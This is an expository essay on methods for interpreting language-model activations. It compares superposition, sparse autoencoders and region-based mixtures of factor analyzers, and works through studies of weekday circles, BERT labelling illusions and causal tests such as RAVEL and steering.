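Most methods for reading activations look for directions rather than clusters, mainly because a language model seems to represent many more features than its vectors have dimensions. Superposition would allow this by letting features overlap, which is easiest to see in two dimensions. For example, three arrows of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart, can stand for the features "French", "cooking" and "baseball". The network represents a text by adding the arrows for the text's features. A direction unit for each arrow then gives these outputs.

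| Features in the text | French unit | Cooking unit | Baseball unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French and cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two dimensions can represent three features as long as the three rarely occur together. Thousands of dimensions have room for far more directions at nearly right angles to one another. The drawback is that each feature is spread across many neurons. Researchers have used this arrangement, called superposition, to explain neurons such as a well-known one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

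A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the mixing. Its encoder assigns a strength to each direction in a large dictionary, with most strengths set to zero. Each dictionary entry is therefore a direction unit rather than a local unit. The decoder multiplies the directions by their strengths and adds them up to rebuild the activation. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few directions at a time. One experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread applied sparse autoencoders to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

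Researchers disagree about how much neurons mix unrelated features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in early image networks on design faults and weak tools rather than superposition. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the directions of a sparse autoencoder.

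These findings concern neurons in the feed-forward steps. The residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, has no neurons, so interpreting it still requires choosing directions or regions. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models fully towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

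### A circle of weekdays

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around one circle and the months around another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate which day or month comes a given number of steps later. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so adding two days is a turn of about 103 degrees. A position on a circle takes two numbers. A sparse autoencoder can cover the circle with several separate directions, but its dictionary doesn't group them.

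Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether a vector halfway between Monday and Tuesday means something in between, as the circle suggests. Working mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, they moved the vector for a weekday around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured how the model's output changed. The output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them.

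They also wrote sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Greater uncertainty mostly moved the vector towards the middle of the circle rather than along the arc between the two days. For pairs of days two apart, the vector's average distance from the middle fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius.

The weekdays therefore behave more like seven clusters arranged in a circle than like points on a continuous curve. A description with one centre per day suits them well, although it leaves out their order. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are already discrete. A continuous concept such as colour might give a different result.

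### A mixture of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activations into regions with a statistical model called a mixture of factor analyzers. Each region has a centre *μ* and a few local axes, which form the columns of a matrix *W*. The model describes an activation in that region as

*x* = *μ* + *Wz* + noise

where *z* lists how far to move along each axis. A region is a Gaussian cloud, densest at its centre and stretched along its axes. It resembles the variant of LVQ in which every prototype has its own relevance matrix, except that the regions have no class labels.

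The assignment to regions is soft. For each region, the method multiplies the region's density at the activation by how common the region is, then divides by the sum of these products over all regions. The result is the region's responsibility for the activation, and the responsibilities add up to 1.

In this invented two-dimensional example, the activation to decompose is (10, 4), and it could belong to either of two equally common regions. Each region has one local axis, (0, 3), and noise with a variance of 1 in both dimensions, so its total variance is 1 along the first dimension and 1 + 3² = 10 along the second.

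| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (10, 0) | (7, 4) |
| Distance from the activation | 4 | 3 |
| Squared distance divided by variance | 16/10 = 1.6 | 9/1 = 9 |
| Responsibility | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Position on the local axis | 1.2 | 0 |

The activation is nearer to B's centre, but it belongs almost entirely to A, because A's cloud extends from its centre towards the activation. The odds in favour of A are *e*^((9 − 1.6)/2), or about 40 to 1. Region A reconstructs the activation as its centre plus 1.2 steps along its axis, (10, 0) + 1.2 × (0, 3) = (10, 3.6). The full reconstruction mixes in a small share of B's reconstruction, giving (9.93, 3.61).

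Shafran and colleagues fitted such mixtures to two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with ten axes each. They used 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. They set the starting centres with *k*-means, as is done for many RBF networks, then adjusted the centres, axes and noise to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

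One region in Llama covers genres of fiction. Moving an activation towards its centre raises the probability of tokens such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". Moving along one of its axes raises the probability of "fantasy", "tale" and "RPG", and another axis does the same for "detective", "espionage" and "spy". The activation for "fantasy" in a film review might therefore decompose into the genre centre plus a step along the first axis.

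The individual axes are less meaningful than this example suggests. The axes (3, 0) and (0, 3) describe the same cloud as that pair rotated by 45 degrees, so both pairs fit the data equally well. The data determine only the space that the axes span together. Similarly, the training data could not determine the individual relevances of two steroids that always rise and fall together.

### How much of a decomposition people can read

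Shafran and colleagues compared regions with sparse autoencoders by decomposing 50 activations with each method and having every part judged interpretable or not. The score is the total length of the interpretable parts divided by the total length of all parts. If a centre has length 9 and a local offset has length 3, and only the centre is interpretable, the score is 0.75. The average score was 0.96 for regions and 0.29 for sparse autoencoders.

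The two methods were tested differently, however. A sparse autoencoder feature counted as interpretable if a language model judged that its existing description on the website Neuronpedia was related to the activation's context. For the local offset in a region, graduate students looked at the ten activations with the most similar local coordinates and the ten with the least similar. They counted the offset as interpretable if the activation shared a concept with the first ten that was missing or much weaker in the others. The test for offsets was looser, because the students could identify the concept after seeing the activations.

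Measuring parts by their length may also favour regions. A centre includes what all the activations in a layer share, which makes it longer but not more informative. A sparse autoencoder usually stores this shared component as a constant, outside its features. Using two parts instead of dozens of active features is still a practical advantage for regions, but a gap of 0.96 to 0.29 probably overstates it.

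The score also does not measure what a decomposition fails to capture. Shafran and colleagues compared the reconstruction error of their mixtures with that of *k*-means, which replaces each activation with the nearest centre. The *k*-means error was 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, so the ten local axes remove only about a quarter to a third of the squared error that centres alone leave, and most of the variation within a region remains unexplained.

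Shafran and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations better in every setting, but their figures show two exceptions. Every mixture did better in the earlier Llama layer, and the largest mixture did better in the later Gemma layer. The size of the reconstruction error doesn't show whether the lost part matters. A better test would be to replace each activation with its reconstruction and measure how much the model's predictions change. This would apply Hofmann and Hammer's substitution check to a language model.

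### One region, one concept?

Some of the fitted regions stand for more than one concept, and some concepts have more than one region.

Some regions are narrow and form around a single word. One in Llama contains uses of "National", and its axes separate contexts that lead to "Register" and "Historic", to "League" and "Hockey", or to "Committee" and "Congress". One in Gemma contains uses of "developing", with axes for developing symptoms, developing countries and developing drugs. An explanation that gave only the region would identify the word but not its meaning in the sentence.

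Other concepts spread over many regions. Happiness and surprise, for instance, have separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. To see how common this is, Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions, found the three nearest centres to each, and used a language model to judge which of these neighbours shared the region's theme. At least one neighbour did for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%.

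These figures mean that, on average, 1.17 of a region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. Most did not, so distance between centres is at best a rough guide to related meaning. The average may still be far above chance, given how many themes thousands of regions must cover, but the study reports no figure for randomly chosen regions.

Researchers also choose the number of regions. As that number grew, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000. Whether "emotions" is one region or twenty therefore depends on the settings and the model. The average distance between centres after training was 108 when *k*-means chose the starting centres and 72 when they were chosen at random. The random start also often led to a worse fit.

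### Earlier words inside a token's vector

Attention lets a token's vector carry information from every earlier token, just as it mixes information between the patches of an image. This is how a language model can represent "National" differently in an article about hockey than in one about Congress. But when an explanation highlights one word, the evidence in that word's vector may have come from an earlier paragraph.

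Gupta and colleagues measured the effect for weekdays. They took tens of thousands of 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and located the last token's vector in the plane of the circle. A vector was typically 0.65 radii from the average for its day. The averages for neighbouring days are 0.90 radii apart, so the midline between them is 0.45 radii from each. In this plane, many Tuesdays would therefore lie closer to the average for Monday or Wednesday than to Tuesday's, although other dimensions may still separate them.

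To find out what caused the scatter, they replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six and kept the earlier text the same. The context shifted all seven vectors by nearly the same amount. After they subtracted the average of the seven from each vector, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the days formed seven clear clusters.

This result suggests that the clusters are real, but they appear clearly only after the effect of context is removed, which a mixture of factor analyzers does not do. The mixture would have to use some of each region's ten axes to describe the shift due to context, and that shift would have to be fitted separately for all seven weekdays. A description based on directions can add the same shift to any weekday.

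When Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "It was 3 pm on Tuesday", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane, mostly along a single direction. The same vector can therefore represent one concept, such as the weekday, by the cluster it falls in and another, such as the time of day, by its position along a line.

To apply the isolation test on images to text, one would keep a word, change everything before it, and check whether the word stays in its region. Shafran and colleagues do not report such a test. The axes of the "National" region suggest that the word would often stay in the region but move within it. A broad region, such as the one for fiction genres, could depend more on the surrounding text.

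### Labels that change with the corpus

Researchers usually name a direction or region by reading the passages that match it best. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this can mislead, because the best matches can suggest a different meaning in each dataset. BERT is an early language model whose final layer represents a sentence with 768 numbers. For one of these, neuron 221, the best-matching sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from a collection of novels were about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

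Anyone who saw only one of these collections would have given the neuron a confident but incomplete label. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of random sets and 80% of the sets for neurons, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions, which nobody would expect to represent anything. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

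Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Each dataset's sentences occupy their own part of the space, and nearby sentences tend to be alike. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a theme, but they come from a different neighbourhood in each dataset. The researchers distinguish three kinds of concept: those that grow stronger along a direction everywhere, those that do so only within one dataset, and local concepts that exist only as clusters.

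Regions should suffer less from this illusion because they are limited in extent. Points far apart can have the same score along a direction, so the top examples from two collections can be completely different. A region gives distant points a tiny density unless its axes stretch that far.

But a mixture can also go wrong when an activation comes from a kind of text missing from the training data. The responsibilities still add up to 1, so the mixture assigns the activation to some region even if none fits. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the reconstruction error will then be high, so a user could catch the mistake by checking the error or the density, but not from the region's label alone. The Prototype Transformer's gates have the same weakness.

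Later work has mainly addressed the problem by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token, using examples from at least two parts of The Pile for each neuron. It notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly in only one kind of text. Shafran and colleagues also used The Pile both to fit the regions and to judge how interpretable they are. The Pile's variety helps, but the score of 0.96 does not show whether the labels would hold in a different collection.

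testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a similar concern about the recent claims for neurons, since one purpose of interpretability is to explain behaviour in situations that nobody anticipated. The labelling tool matters too. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated jobs as well. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", and the tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier words.

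### Whether the model uses the regions

ProtoPNet bases its decision on the distances it computes to its prototypes, whereas Llama never computes the distance to any of Shafran and colleagues' centres. "This activation lies in the fiction-genre region" can therefore be a true description of the vector without explaining why the model chose the next word. To establish how far a region found after training is faithful, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the output changes as the region's label predicts.

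Shafran and colleagues ran two tests in which they swapped parts of a vector. The first, RAVEL, tests whether a method can change one fact about a place without changing others. For example, a researcher runs the model on a sentence about Paris and replaces chosen parts of the vector with the same parts from a sentence about Tokyo. If those parts encode the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still give its language as French. The second test applies the same kind of swap to the position of the correct answer in a list of multiple-choice options. An algorithm uses labelled examples to choose which parts to swap.

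The table gives the scores as percentages. "Main directions" are those along which activations vary most, found by principal component analysis. "Raw coordinates" are the numbers in the activation vector. DAS uses the labelled examples both to learn the directions and to choose among them.

| Model and test | Main directions | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | Raw coordinates | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
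| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

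Regions outperformed the sparse autoencoder in every comparison. For these comparisons, Shafran and colleagues used mixtures of 25 to 250 regions instead of the large ones fitted to The Pile. They fitted these smaller mixtures to the benchmark's own training examples, while the sparse autoencoders were trained on general text, which may explain some of the advantage.

It is also unclear how much the regions contributed. In Gemma, using only the centres gave about the same scores on RAVEL as the full method (86%, 64% and 59%). But a single factor analyzer, which has only one centre and so no regions to choose between, did equally well. A fact such as the continent can apparently be read either from the region an activation falls in or from its position along a few directions that apply everywhere.

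On multiple choice, by contrast, using only the centres lowered Gemma's score from 80% to 39%. The full method scored a similar 36% to 47% in the first 17 layers, before the position of the answer seems to become available, so the centres alone probably carried almost no information about that position. This is another problem for "one region, one concept", because here the variable that decides the answer lies in the local coordinates rather than the region.

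The single factor analyzer reached only 35% on this test, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that more complex settings need local structure. But the analyzer may have had too few directions, since it had only as many as one region, 25 or 50. The main directions also apply to the whole space, and they scored 77.9% and 74.3%.

A recent tool for reading activations also combines the two approaches. The Jacobian lens finds concepts in a model's intermediate layers by calculating how small changes to an activation would affect the output, averaged over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters and calculates a separate average for each. It then combines these averages using learned weights, which mainly serve to discard the clusters that give poor results. The clusters help build the lens,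 but the finished lens treats every activation in a layer the same way.

Shafran and colleagues used the large mixtures for steering, which is a more direct intervention. They moved an activation part of the way towards a region's centre, had the model continue the words "I think that", and asked another language model to rate how well the text matched the region's label and how fluent it was. They tried 15 steering strengths and kept the best. In Gemma, the median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders. In Llama it was about a third higher, but the gain did not hold in the earlier of the two layers.

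Writing the concept into the prompt worked better than either method. Steering towards a centre also made Gemma's text less fluent, with ratings of 0.84 to 0.90 out of 2, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for sparse autoencoders. At a strength of 0.5, steering removes half of the original activation, along with any information it held about the text so far. If the model then writes about horror films, the centre is enough to produce the topic, but this doesn't show that the region caused the model to mention a horror film unprompted. To test that, researchers would have to remove the region's contribution from the original text's activations and see whether the mention disappears.

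The weekday circle shows why such tests matter, because position on it seems to encode the hour but has little effect on the hour that the model predicts. Times early in the day shift the vector slightly towards the previous day, and late times shift it towards the next. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shift it around the circle by similar amounts. When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector halfway to a neighbouring day, the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along a direction outside the circle changed it by between one and two hours.

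The same study provides some of the best evidence that a model treats certain regions as units. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly small changes at an early layer affected a late one, and found seven areas of low sensitivity, one around each day of the week. Inside each area, the later layers respond in nearly the same way to slightly different vectors, as one would expect if the network used the region rather than the exact position.

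The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B, but in GPT-2 XL it was clear mainly for movements around the circle. Part of the pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know what causes these areas of low sensitivity, or whether they reliably mark where real activations lie.
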